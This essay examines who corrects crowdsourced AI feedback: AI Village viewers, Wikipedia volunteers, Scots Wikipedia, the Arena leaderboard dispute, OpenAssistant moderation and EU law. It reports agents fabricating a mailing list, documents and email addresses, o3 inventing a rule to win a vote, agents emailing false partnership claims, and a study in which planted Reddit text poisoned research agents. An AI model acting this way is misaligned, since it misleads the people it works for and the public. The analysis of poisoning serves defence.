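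| Overwrite | Replaces the entry. Unless the host saves old versions, nobody can get the original back. |
| Delete | Removes the entry, and on some sites every reply beneath it. |
| Warn | Leaves the entry alone but makes other people, or an AI agent, distrust its author. |
| Instruct the AI | Can change an agent's next action and what it writes in its notes. |

People start correcting others when they see a mistake and nobody in charge seems to be dealing with it. Fixing an entry may take seconds, while finding out whom to contact can take much longer. OpenAssistant's volunteers, by contrast, labelled messages because the site asked them to. If a host leaves that work undone, the people who care most about mistakes will probably do it, though they may not be the most knowledgeable.

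A lightly moderated space may contain little abuse to correct. The Next Web's *This blank Google doc restored our faith in humanity* (2018) describes a blank document that the technology site let anyone on the web edit. The site sent the link to tens of thousands of newsletter subscribers and tweeted it to about 2 million people. A staff member watched for hours and found nothing racist or sexist to delete.

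Visitors still overwrote each other. Some tried to write a serious newsletter, and someone changed their text into Comic Sans, a typeface many people find childish. When one visitor called the project stupid, another edited the complaint into a joke. Many of these visitors probably liked the newsletter already, and the article covers only the document's first day or so, so it is weak evidence that a permanent channel would stay friendly. But it does show that people will overwrite each other even when there are no vandals.

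### Helpers and pranksters in the AI Village

AI Digest, the charity that runs the AI Village, started it in April 2025 with four agents. It gave each agent a computer and told them to choose a charity and raise money for it. Binksmith, who founded AI Digest, says agents of that generation were so bad at using computers and deciding what to do that they needed viewers' help to make progress.

Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted an email to thank the donors, then made up an address to send it to. A human had to point out that the address wasn't real, so debugging wouldn't get the email delivered.

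Viewers could also respond faster than the host. For their next project, the agents planned a public event in San Francisco to celebrate a story they had written. One of them emailed AI Digest to ask if someone could phone a library about a room. Ten minutes later, a viewer offered to make the call and then noticed that the agents could book online instead, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*.

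Another viewer helped Claude Opus 4 during a contest to sell merchandise. The agent had spent more than 75 minutes on a "Create store" button that seemed broken, and the viewer explained that the store's name was too long. This account comes from AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, part of a timeline on the Village's website. An AI model wrote the timeline's summaries, and AI Digest warns that they may contain errors.

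Other viewers treated the agents as free labour or entertainment. They got the agents to play Wordle, build an arcade game and write maths exercises in Spanish for someone's daughter. They also asked for a four-day itinerary for Warsaw, encouraged the agents to look at cat pictures and requested emails about budgies. Tekofsky recalls that AI Digest had to introduce chat moderation a little earlier than planned.

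In *The AI Village*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Binksmith said there was plenty of mischief, but the people who stayed and wrote most of the messages were often helpful. This was an impression rather than a count.

### Whom the agents believed

An accurate correction doesn't help if the agent doesn't believe it. While the agents were planning their event, OpenAI's o3 claimed that the team had a mailing list of 93 people. The list never existed, but all four agents spent four days trying to recover it, even though several viewers repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Tekofsky says in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the episode wasted more than eight hours of the agents' time.

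Binksmith later corrected a related false memory about lost responses to a sign-up form. In a message in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, Binksmith told the agents that one of them had probably made this up and the rest had recorded it in their memories.

The agents had little to help them tell a reliable correction from a prank. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that nothing in the chat marked the hosts' messages, although the agents had learned that Binksmith and a colleague could often fix things. Viewers' corrections looked just like their jokes, and the correction about the mailing list also contradicted the agents' own notes.

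The agents were much quicker to believe some false claims. On the second day of the merchandise contest, viewers began posting invented market news. In *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, Gemini 2.5 Pro describes how accounts such as "POTUS_live" and "SEC Squirrel" announced a worldwide shift towards bear-themed goods. Within half an hour, the agent replaced its planned design, a neural network blooming like a flower, with a Japanese bear.

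The viewers' fake news was inconsistent. They claimed that squirrel merchandise was up 225% and that a presidential decree had subsidised Japanese bears by 35%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already designed a squirrel shirt when one viewer then claimed that the European Union had banned squirrel merchandise.

A few days earlier, viewers had also argued over what the agents should believe. AI Digest's *Holiday* reports that a user called UnusualSquirrel urged the agents to organise their work with "7D OS", a framework whose seven dimensions included Spirit and Void. Three other users warned the agents that this was an attempt to jailbreak or mentally hijack them. o3 claimed that the team had been tracking some of these dimensions since March and was working 18% faster as a result, though the Village had only opened in April. When people pressed o3, it admitted that the supporting document existed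 only in its private drafts.

The warnings worked, and the agents went back to their tasks. The three users were right that 7D OS was a distraction, but it's less clear that it was an attack, because UnusualSquirrel may have sincerely believed in it. Later in the same session, one of the three, dripgrind, also changed the agents' plans. After dripgrind told them that the timezone tool they planned to build would face too much competition, they switched to researching what users wanted.

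At one point Claude Opus 4 kept notes on which viewers were helpful and which it shouldn't trust. According to Binksmith, the agents were still polite to nearly everyone in the chat. This was a sensible way to treat strangers, although Binksmith didn't say how accurate the notes were.

### Whose ideas were they?

AI Digest wanted to see what agents would do when it gave them a goal. Even good advice from viewers contaminated the results, because it became hard to tell which ideas came from the agents.

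AI Digest's recap, for example, lists the agents' human names among the signs that they had developed something like personalities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had named itself Claude Sinclair, and o3 was briefly Olivia Zhao. But in the podcast interview, Binksmith traced the names to a viewer, who had suggested that venues might be ignoring emails because they were signed with an AI model's name. People who read only the recap wouldn't know that a viewer had prompted the idea.

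Viewers may also have prompted behaviour that looked like a struggle for power. The agents voted on whether to replace o3 as their leader, and o3 cited a rule that didn't exist to break a tie in its own favour. Binksmith thought users had suggested the election, though o3 seems to have invented the rule itself. A viewer also proposed the "dark overlord" persona that Claude Opus 4 used for days, until Binksmith asked it to stop.

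AI Digest later closed the chat to viewers. Binksmith explains that more capable agents could now act independently, and that the team wanted to be confident that the agents had invented their own strategies. Binksmith says only that the later strategies were "probably" the agents' own, because the agents read the web and receive emails from strangers. Binksmith says viewers could write until August 2025, but Tekofsky and an editor's note in Gemini's post both place the closure during the merchandise contest, which ran from 26 June to mid-July. Tekofsky says it happened midway through.

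*More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that newer agents raised only $510 in a second fundraiser, compared with about $2,000 in a similar number of hours in 2025. Viewers had been the main donors the first time, and fewer people followed the second fundraiser, partly because they could no longer join the chat. The novelty had also worn off, and the new agents advertised mostly to other AI agents. The 2025 total therefore depended on viewers' enthusiasm as well as the agents' skill, but we can't tell from this comparison how much the open chat added.

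Closing the chat to viewers also removed people who might have noticed mistakes. In the first season, a viewer had caught an invented email address. Tekofsky reports that later in 2025, after the chat had closed, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained false claims such as invented partnerships with charities. Only dozens reached anyone, because the agents had made up many of the addresses.

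AI Digest can partly separate viewers' ideas from the agents' by using its *AI Village dataset*. The dataset contains about 123,000 chat messages from agents and humans, with the speaker and time of each, and a log of changes to the agents' software. A researcher can check whether a viewer suggested a strategy shortly before an agent adopted it. That can't prove that the agent needed the suggestion, but it is far more than the library could learn from its page.

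### How fast Wikipedia's volunteers work

Researchers have much better measurements for Wikipedia, which saves the old versions of its articles. Almost anyone can undo an edit there, and many volunteers watch recent changes for vandalism. Most appointed themselves, but they follow rules the community wrote, and administrators can block people who break those rules.

Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave (2004), in *Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with history flow Visualizations*, looked at cases where someone had deleted most of a Wikipedia article. Volunteers repaired half of these within about three minutes. When the vandal had also added an obscene word, they repaired half in under two minutes. The average repair times were days, because a few cases went unnoticed for a long time.

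The number of people who see the damage matters more than how long it lasts. Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues estimated in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (2007) that volunteers repaired 42% of damage almost immediately, before it was likely to mislead anyone, and that about 11% of incidents lasted for more than 100 page views.

Some of this speed comes from software. ClueBot NG, a program that automatically undoes likely vandalism, stopped working four times in early 2011. In *When the Levee Breaks* (2013), Geiger and Halfaker found that bad edits took almost twice as long to undo during these outages, though people did eventually undo them. A new feedback channel has neither Wikipedia's software nor its many volunteers, so its host shouldn't expect visitors to fix vandalism within minutes.

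### Good newcomers who leave

Fast correction can drive away people who were trying to help. The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia began to fall in 2007. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013) had people judge samples of newcomers' early edits. They found that the share of newcomers who made good-faith contributions had stayed fairly steady for years. But experienced editors and their software were rejecting more of those newcomers' work, and newcomers whose work was rejected were less likely to stay.

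This doesn't prove that the rejections caused people to leave, since someone who makes a weak first edit may also be less committed. Judging the edits by hand reduces that problem but doesn't remove it.

Undoing edits may still be worthwhile overall. *Don't Bite the Newbies* (Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl, 2011) found that having their edits undone strongly discouraged people, but that Wikipedia gained more good work from the practice than it lost. The harm was greatest when a very experienced editor undid a newcomer's work. The trade-off might be worse for a feedback channel, which needs input from many different people. If the regulars drive newcomers away, the data may contain fewer errors but represent the public less well.

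### The teenager who wrote Scots Wikipedia

Volunteers can only correct mistakes they recognise. Scots, a language closely related to English, has its own edition of Wikipedia. In August 2020 a Reddit user called Ultach revealed that one person who couldn't speak Scots had written around 20,000 of its articles, about a third of the total. Neatorama's *The Scots Wikipedia was Mainly Written by a Teenager* (2020) relays Ultach's account. The editor had started at 12 and had since become an administrator of the Scots edition.

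Other estimates put the editor's share as high as half. Quartz's *The Scots Wikipedia page scandal highlights AI's data problem* (2020) describes the articles as English with a put-on Scottish accent that ignored real Scots grammar and vocabulary.

The editor seems to have meant well. Boing Boing's *Almost every article on the Scots version of Wikipedia* quotes the editor as saying they wouldn't mind if others undid all their edits, deleted their articles and banned them for good.

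National Geographic's *Can TikTok resurrect Scots?* reports that the problem lasted for most of a decade. To someone who knows only English, real Scots can look like English in a Scottish accent, so most visitors couldn't have told it from the faulty Scots. Another Wikipedia editor had even proposed closing the whole edition, mistakenly believing it was a practical joke. The editor who wrote the faulty Scots probably made things worse by writing so much of it, because newcomers who checked a sentence against other articles would often have been checking it against the same person's writing.

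After the discovery, Scots speakers and other Wikipedia editors reviewed the articles and deleted most of those the teenager had written. Scots Wikipedia shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 40,000 in 2021, and now has about 34,000.

Deleting an article from Wikipedia doesn't remove it from copies that AI developers have already made. Quartz warned that some models might have learned Scots almost entirely from the false version, because so little other Scots text was online. David Yarowsky, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Quartz that people underestimate Wikipedia's importance for training language technology.

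Developers do train on Scots Wikipedia. Wikilangs' *Scots* is a collection of simple language models built from it, though it is unclear whether the text dates from before or after the deletions. The blog post *scots wiki* notes that many popular word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, also come from Wikipedia. This is good evidence that false Scots could have got into AI systems, but Quartz described the risk without measuring an effect, so there is no evidence here of how badly it affected them.

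### What the last version leaves out

Scots Wikipedia at least recorded who wrote each article, so once Ultach identified the editor, volunteers could find the rest of that editor's work. Suppose the library's feedback page also lets visitors label the chatbot's answers "correct", "wrong" or "out of date", but stores only the latest label. The chatbot has correctly said that children's books have no late fees.

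On Monday, Marek labels this answer "wrong" to cause trouble. On Tuesday, Ruth half remembers hearing that the fees were coming back, so she changes the label to "out of date". On Wednesday, Tom reads the sign at the library desk and changes the label to "correct".

The page now has the right label, but the staff can't distinguish it from one that nobody disputed. They have no reason to check Marek's other labels, and they can't see that Ruth sometimes relies on a poor memory.

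On Friday afternoon, Ruth notices Tom's change and puts "out of date" back. The training program runs that night and treats both "wrong" and "out of date" as a thumbs-down. It makes the true answer less likely, just as it would have if everyone had left Marek's label alone. The dataset contains neither Tom's label nor any other sign that anyone disagreed.

With a complete history, the staff would have four labels from three people. A vote still wouldn't settle the question, because each person chose a different label. If the staff counted edits instead of people, Ruth's label would win with two. But they would know that the answer was disputed, and they could check it against their own sign in a minute.

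### Should a host rely on them?

The best argument for self-appointed correctors is that a small host may have nobody else to catch mistakes. Staff can't watch a channel all day or know every subject, but a large group of visitors will often include someone who recognises a particular mistake. The viewer who worked out why Claude Opus 4 couldn't create its store saved the agent from wasting more time, and a formal procedure probably wouldn't have helped as quickly.

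The objection that nobody gave these volunteers the right to overrule others isn't very convincing on a site like Wikipedia, where the host invites everyone to edit and the community has agreed on rules for doing so. It is much stronger for ratings and votes. Someone who thinks a model is overrated might vote against it on Arena to correct the ranking, even when its answer is better. They may mean well, but a host that wants each visitor's honest opinion of two answers has received a false vote.

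People also need a way to challenge a correction. Wikipedia has discussion pages for its articles and procedures for settling disputes, although some editors give up instead of using them. A contributor to a simple feedback page may never find out that someone has changed their entry. If they do, they can only change it back, which can start an edit war where people repeatedly undo each other's changes. The result then depends on who has the most free time, and someone who is confident but wrong can easily outlast the person who is right.

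The risk depends largely on whether others can reverse the correction. A host loses little by letting anyone reply to an entry, flag it or add a separate label, because the original remains. Letting anyone overwrite or delete entries is reasonable only if the host keeps the old versions and someone reviews disputed entries. Advice to a live agent is harder to reverse, because the agent may act on it before anyone can object. That immediacy also made viewers' corrections most useful to the AI Village's early agents, which could still change course when the corrections arrived.

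## Who answers for a shared channel

In the library example, neither the library nor its contractor would deal with the false entry Tom reported. Larger channels divide the work among more parties, and each sees only part of what happens.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it loses if the channel is spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Every entry, and often the account or internet address behind it | The rules, the entries and who may contribute | The dataset or ranking, and contributors' trust |
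| Developer who trains on the data | The entries it receives, often without names | What goes into training, and the model itself | The quality of its model, and the cost of retraining |
| Contributor | Their own entries, and other people's if the site shows them | Their own entries, and sometimes other people's | The time they gave |
| Volunteer moderator | Public entries and complaints about them | Entries and membership in one area | Unpaid hours, and a community they care about |
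| Later user of the dataset | The published file | Only their own copy | Any work they have built on it |

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI both hosts ChatGPT's rating buttons and trains on the ratings, so it could withdraw the flattering model without anyone else's help. On Reddit, volunteers moderate the forums while other companies train models on the posts. Google and OpenAI have had agreements to do so since 2024, according to the Polish magazine Krytyka Polityczna. A moderator can delete a false post but doesn't know which models will learn from it. The companies, which can leave the post out of their training data, know much less about the forum it came from.

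### How a bad entry gets past everyone

Suppose the library publishes its feedback page as a dataset, and a university uses it to build a chatbot for every library in the county. The dataset still contains the late fee that Joan copied from another chatbot. Ruth read the fee but assumed the staff would know their own fees. The staff thought the contractor's program removed mistakes, but the contractor had set it to reject only blank and obscene entries, since a contractor can't be expected to know what a library charges. The university's researchers saw the library's name on the dataset and trusted its information about the library. Each had a sensible reason not to check, and nobody compared the fee with the sign on the desk.

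If Ruth, the staff, the contractor and the university had each checked, with an independent 50% chance of noticing the mistake, all four would have missed it only about 6% of the time. When each relies on the others to check, nobody does, so the mistake always gets through.

The rabies story that a protest group got into DuckDuckGo's AI answers also passed through several companies. DuckDuckGo could correct its own answer, but it did not control the Reddit posts or the models, which come from companies such as Google and OpenAI, according to Krytyka Polityczna.

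### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), by the ecologist Garrett Hardin, gives the best-known account of why people spoil things they share. Hardin imagined a pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it, while all the herders share the damage from overgrazing. Each herder therefore has a reason to keep adding cows until the pasture is ruined.

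Contamination fits Hardin's account of pollution well. He described pollution as the tragedy of the commons in reverse, where people put something harmful into a shared resource instead of taking something out. His grazing example is an imperfect comparison, because copying a dataset doesn't use it up.

Suppose 1,000 volunteers are building a dataset that they all hope to use. One of them saves 20 minutes by pasting in a chatbot's answer, and the drop in quality later wastes one minute of every volunteer's time. The group loses 1,000 minutes, but the person who pasted the answer still saves a net 19 minutes. If all 1,000 do the same, each saves 20 minutes but loses 1,000.

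Hardin thought the remedy was private ownership or rules backed by coercion. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that many groups had managed shared resources for centuries without selling them off or handing them to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Hardin later accepted that his argument applied to unmanaged commons.

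Ostrom compared arrangements that lasted with others that failed and listed eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet. Five are especially relevant to feedback channels.

Clear boundaries are the hardest condition for an open channel to meet, because its host doesn't select the contributors. A host can set a partial boundary, as TTS Arena does by requiring accounts to be at least 30 days old. Limits on who takes the data matter too. Anyone can download OpenAssistant's dataset, and its volunteers can't know who has.

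Ostrom also found that people in lasting groups could help change the rules. Wikipedia's editors write most of their own rules. Arena invites suggestions by email and on the code-sharing site GitHub, but the company decides. People who press ChatGPT's thumbs-down button have no say in how OpenAI uses their feedback.

Successful groups also monitored each other. In Törbel, the official who caught people with too many cows kept half of the fines. Wikipedia's public edit history lets anyone monitor other editors, though without a similar reward. Outsiders can check Arena's ranking software and the share of votes it releases, but only OpenAI can look for suspicious patterns in ChatGPT's ratings.

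Penalties in these groups usually started small, because a first offense might have been a mistake. Wikipedia's administrators often warn users before blocking them. By comparison, OpenAssistant's bans for pasting from ChatGPT seem harsh for someone like Joan. However, a warning has less force among strangers who can return under another name.

The last of the five conditions is a cheap way to settle disputes. Farmers who share irrigation canals around Valencia take their disputes to a water court that meets every Thursday outside the cathedral. When a company throws out a contributor's rating, the contributor usually isn't told and so can't appeal.

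Wikipedia meets most of these conditions, while a thumbs button meets almost none. But the thumbs button has an owner who bears the loss if bad ratings spoil the model, which is close to Hardin's remedy. The most exposed channel is a volunteer dataset that has no such owner and gives its contributors little power to govern it. The groups Ostrom studied had between 50 and 15,000 members, who depended heavily on the resource. OpenAssistant's 13,500 volunteers are within that range, but presumably few of them needed the dataset to make a living.

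### The dispute over Arena

Arena's visitors vote for free, and AI companies compete for the rankings those votes produce, so its host has duties to both. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused the host of favouring a few large companies. They combined records of about 2 million contests and examined 243 models.

The most serious charge in "The Leaderboard Illusion" was that Arena let certain companies test many unreleased versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. The paper counted 27 versions from Meta in a single month before Llama 4's release. As the research on duplicate models showed, picking the best of many scores rewards luck as well as quality.

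They also accused Arena of showing some companies' models much more often than others'. The highest daily sampling rate for Google or OpenAI was 34%, about ten times the highest rate for the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Each appearance gives a developer data as well as votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had received 29.7% combined.

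That data may be valuable. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also found that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its official list of retired models included only 47.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on Arena. They disclosed this and said they began investigating after one of their models appeared less often than they expected.

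LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased Cohere models since January 2025, more than it had tested for OpenAI or xAI. The Cohere figure is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it seems, because Singh and colleagues say Cohere did no private testing before it submitted versions for their study.

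Arena had a better case on the size of the advantage. The study's figure of 100 points or more came from a simulation, and Arena said the researchers had chosen the amount of luck in it arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrived. A model with an 11-point lead should win about 52% of its contests, which is a tiny difference in quality but could still reorder models with nearly equal scores. Arena also pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so doubling a score there doesn't show that a model would do equally well with Arena's visitors.

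One disagreement was mostly about definitions. Arena complained that Singh and colleagues put open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The study gave 8.9% for fully open-source models and counted models with downloadable weights separately. The two groups together come to 38.6%.

Arena didn't deny that companies could test many versions privately or that it showed the best models more often. It said showing them more often made the site better for visitors. That is a reasonable aim for a website, but the practice gives the companies already at the top more data they can use to stay there.

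Arena's policy still allows private testing. A company receives the results privately and can withdraw a version before testing ends. Singh and colleagues had asked for a published limit, such as three versions at a time, and for permanent publication of every score, but the policy includes neither. Arena did adopt their proposal for a public list of retired models. It also now requires a company that gets an early score for an unreleased model to confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and removes the score if the company releases a different one.

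Arena now typically gives publicly available models an equal chance of appearing, though it may adjust those chances. It reweights the votes so that these adjustments don't bias the scores, but reweighting can't equalize access to data. Arena gives companies conversations from the tests of their unreleased models, so a company that tests ten versions can still collect more of the public's questions than a company that tests one.

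### Moderators whose sites feed AI answers

Reddit's moderators and Wikipedia's editors volunteered to look after their sites for human readers. AI search tools now use the same pages as evidence. According to Krytyka Polityczna, the marketing data company Semrush analyzed 126 million AI answers from early 2026 and counted Reddit as a source about 77 million times.

The Cornell Tech experiment with 13 planted words shows how much AI research tools depend on volunteers. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested three freely available tools that search the web many times and then write a report. The tools often retrieved the same few Reddit or Wikipedia pages for different questions on a topic, so an attacker could influence many answers by adding text to one page. When the researchers altered one search result, the tools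 retrieved it in 57% to 76% of runs. They named an invented product in 22% to 37% of all reports, and in 38% to 51% of the reports for which they had retrieved the altered text.

A made-up roadside assistance company got into reports much more easily than a made-up cryptocurrency. The researchers couldn't test the attack on OpenAI's or Google's research tools without posting false material on the real web, which they considered unethical.

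A moderator would have trouble spotting such a short addition. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Zhang said that real people also recommend restaurants, so a moderator can't ban a comment just because it might mislead an AI tool. Automatic filters may be no better. The researchers tried three that look for unnatural text, but the planted sentences read more smoothly than ordinary Reddit comments, so a filter that discarded the oddest text would have removed real people's comments and kept the planted ones.

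A moderator of r/biohackers, the forum that peptide sellers had spammed, gave 404 Media an example. Someone posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app and asked for advice about cholesterol. After people had replied, the poster edited the message to add a link to the app, saying readers kept asking for it. The moderator believed the app's makers were behind the post and had used bots for some of the comments. Anyone who checked the post when it first appeared would not have seen the link. Moderators can also mistake honest members for spammers, and one quoted by Jacobs called the risk of over-moderation "very real".

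After moderators of a supplements forum acknowledged that companies were already trying this kind of attack, the Cornell team simulated one with 460 questions about supplements. In 10% of their reports, the tools recommended a compound that doesn't exist. False material can also last a long time on a site run by volunteers. The team mentions an editor on the Chinese Wikipedia whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history survived for more than a decade.

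Triedman told 404 Media that language models "export their trust" to the moderation on sites like Reddit and Wikipedia. But the models may not use all of that moderation. According to Krytyka Polityczna, the researchers say that other users' downvotes make little or no difference to the AI tools. A comment that a community has rejected can therefore still appear in an answer.

Zhang thinks the problem is mainly for AI companies to solve, and the experiments give that view some support. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight sites with user-written content in one tool, the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though they caution that the score may not reflect the loss of first-hand advice. Having a language model screen only the text from such sites would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls, which a company can pay for, while volunteers would have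 to put in more hours. Zhang and colleagues give no figure for how much planted text this screening would catch.

Reddit told 404 Media that it had 20 years of experience removing manipulated content and would ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that they were human. It removes nearly 2 million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026). These measures should help against bots, but not against a real person a company has paid to recommend something.

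### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act mentions data poisoning only in its rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples of these systems, such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who can get a loan. A library's information chatbot wouldn't normally count as high-risk, even if the public helps to train it.

| What a company provides | Duties relevant to contaminated feedback | In force from |
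|---|---|---|
| High-risk system in a listed area, such as exam scoring | Manage data quality, limit the effects of errors, guard against data poisoning | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk system in a regulated product, such as a medical device | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose model with "systemic risk" | Provide adequate cybersecurity | 2 August 2025 |
| Other general-purpose model | Publish a summary of the training content, with no specific duty to keep it clean | 2 August 2025 |

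The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the dates for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt from these duties unless its design later changes significantly. The amendment didn't delay the rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026.

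For high-risk systems, the Act covers honest mistakes as well as vandalism. The European Commission's *Article 10* page sets out duties to manage where data comes from and how people label and clean it. The data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". According to the Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must make systems resilient to errors and, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. If a system keeps learning after release, providers must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs will shape what it learns next.

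Article 15 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that is hard to apply to an open channel because the host has invited everyone to contribute. Marek had permission to use the library's page, but a court might still decide that nobody had authorised him to sabotage the chatbot. The sentence about data poisoning doesn't repeat the word "unauthorised", so it might apply even if he was authorised.

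Large chatbots are more likely to fall under the rules for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) infer that the cybersecurity duty for these models includes attacks such as data poisoning, although the relevant article of the Act doesn't name them. They find no equivalent duty to protect such models from unintentional errors. The Act therefore probably requires the developer of a leading chatbot to guard against people like Marek, though it has no express requirement covering people like Joan.

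Companies can follow a voluntary EU code to show that they meet the duties for systemic-risk models. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code's measures against insiders include checking training data for signs of tampering. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines insiders by their access to an organisation's sensitive resources, which someone pressing a thumbs button doesn't have. A careful company would check the public's ratings too, but the code doesn't clearly require it to.

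The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists data poisoning as a risk. In its *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, the government said it had added the "data custodian", the party that looks after the data, to the groups the code addresses.

The law is less clear about people who submit poisoned data. An article reposted on SoylentNews as *In the face of rampant AI* suggests that they might face criminal penalties under American or British computer misuse laws and would probably be breaking AI companies' terms of service.

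Terms of service usually let the host use whatever people submit, make contributors responsible for it, and promise nothing about its accuracy. Reddit's user agreement describes moderating as an unofficial, voluntary position and disclaims responsibility for what moderators do. OpenAssistant released its dataset under the Apache licence, which offers material "as is", so later users have no guarantee either. On paper, responsibility often falls on an anonymous contributor whom nobody can find.

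A court can hold the company that presents an AI answer responsible for it. 404 Media reports that a German court has ruled that Google can be liable for what its AI search summaries show. Such a ruling gives such companies a reason to check their sources, whoever wrote the original post.

### Where no rule names anyone

The EU AI Act's data-poisoning duties cover AI systems and models but not the rankings that compare them, so they don't make anyone responsible for false votes on a leaderboard. The duties apply to companies that provide systems or models, so a volunteer group that publishes only a dataset has no such duty to clean it. A developer who trains on that dataset may have none either if the model is neither high-risk nor large enough to pose a systemic risk.

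None of these rules requires an AI company to warn a forum's moderators that its answers rely heavily on their pages. They also don't require a host that finds false entries in a dataset to tell the people who have already downloaded it. The university in the library example could keep using Joan's late fee for years after the library deleted it.

Hosts can settle some of this by agreement. The library's contract could have named one person to remove entries, answer complaints and, if necessary, stop the Friday training run. Tom's message on Thursday would then have reached someone who still had a day to act on it.

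## Rules and checks at the point of collection

The library learned of Marek's entry only because Tom happened to report it. A host can instead have people check every entry as it arrives. OpenAssistant did this on a large scale by having the volunteers who wrote most of its messages also check each other's work.

### How a message got through OpenAssistant

A volunteer's opening question had to be drawn in a lottery and pass a review before anyone could answer it. The lottery was necessary because volunteers liked writing opening questions and produced far more than the others could answer. Of the 66,497 conversations in the dataset, 52,159 consisted of a single question still waiting in the lottery. The lottery didn't check quality, but it kept new questions from taking up all of the volunteers' time.

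Kilcher and colleagues changed the settings during the project, but the published settings required three volunteers to review each opening question for spam and guideline violations. The software accepted a question if its score reached 0.6 out of 1, so at least two of the three had to approve if each answered only yes or no. If a question failed, the software marked the conversation "aborted low-grade" and stopped collecting replies.

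If the question passed, the site asked for up to two competing answers, then a follow-up question to each, and aimed for a conversation of nine messages. Three volunteers reviewed each reply, and three ranked the competing answers. The conversation was complete once it reached its target size and volunteers had finished reviewing it.

The software deleted any reply that received more than four red flags. It sent other complaints to human moderators, including those about hate speech, sexual content, personal information and the wrong language. It also halted a conversation if more than 25 people declined to reply to the same message.

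Three reviewers are good at stopping obvious abuse. If each has a 95% chance of rejecting an obscene message, and they judge independently, at least two will accept it less than 1% of the time. But if each has only a 30% chance of noticing an invented late fee, at least two will accept it 78% of the time. The guidelines told volunteers to research whether an answer was accurate and to skip it if they couldn't tell, but skipping helps only if another reviewer can tell.

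### Delayed points and the Trollboard

OpenAssistant withheld many of the points for a contribution until other volunteers had judged it, and an answer could lose points if they labelled it spam or voted it down. This kept volunteers from climbing the leaderboard just by submitting rubbish quickly, though they could still score well by pasting in a polished answer from ChatGPT.

Moderators had a second leaderboard, the "Trollboard", which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and downvotes they had received. A few moderators could use it to review a suspicious user's whole record instead of waiting for each bad message. Kilcher and colleagues call it effective but do not report how many people were caught or wrongly accused through it. Someone whose false answers sounded convincing would not rank high on the Trollboard, and a hostile group could push an honest person up it. It was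 therefore sensible to use the ranking only to choose whom to review and to leave the decision to moderators.

OpenAssistant kept deleted messages on file and only left them out of the training data, so a moderator's mistake didn't destroy anyone's work. The project eventually released these messages in a separate spam file, and notes that a wrong language label was a frequent reason for deletion.

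### What the deletion figures show

Kilcher and colleagues used Detoxify, a program that scores text for six kinds of toxicity, to test the moderation. Volunteers and moderators had removed 3,422 (4.6%) of the 74,781 messages in the sample, which covered five languages. The deleted messages had higher average scores than the remaining ones on all six measures.

| Average Detoxify score | Deleted messages | Kept messages |
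|---|---|---|
| Obscenity | 1.965% | 0.574% |
| Attacks on people's identity | 0.651% | 0.121% |
| Sexually explicit content | 1.39% | 0.177% |

This is good evidence that moderation removed toxic messages more often than harmless ones. But even the deleted messages had low toxicity scores, so toxicity probably wasn't the reason for most deletions. Kilcher and colleagues suggest factual errors and poor grammar as other reasons.

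The scores can't be used to count the bad entries that got through, because a program like Detoxify gives even harmless text a small score. If the scores were exact probabilities, there would be about 67 obscene messages among those deleted and 410 among those kept, because the project kept 21 times as many messages as it deleted. The averages are therefore compatible with most of the obscene messages staying in the dataset. Detoxify also can't detect whether a polite answer is false.

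We can't tell how many good entries the project lost either. Deleting a message also removed every reply beneath it, so some of the 3,422 deleted messages may have been good answers to bad questions. To measure how often bad messages are kept and good ones deleted, a host could mix random samples of kept and deleted messages and have people judge them without being told which are which.

### What accounts cost

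Many hosts' first defence is to require an account. This stops people who act on impulse and lets hosts ban someone or remove all their entries, but it also puts off people who would have helped.

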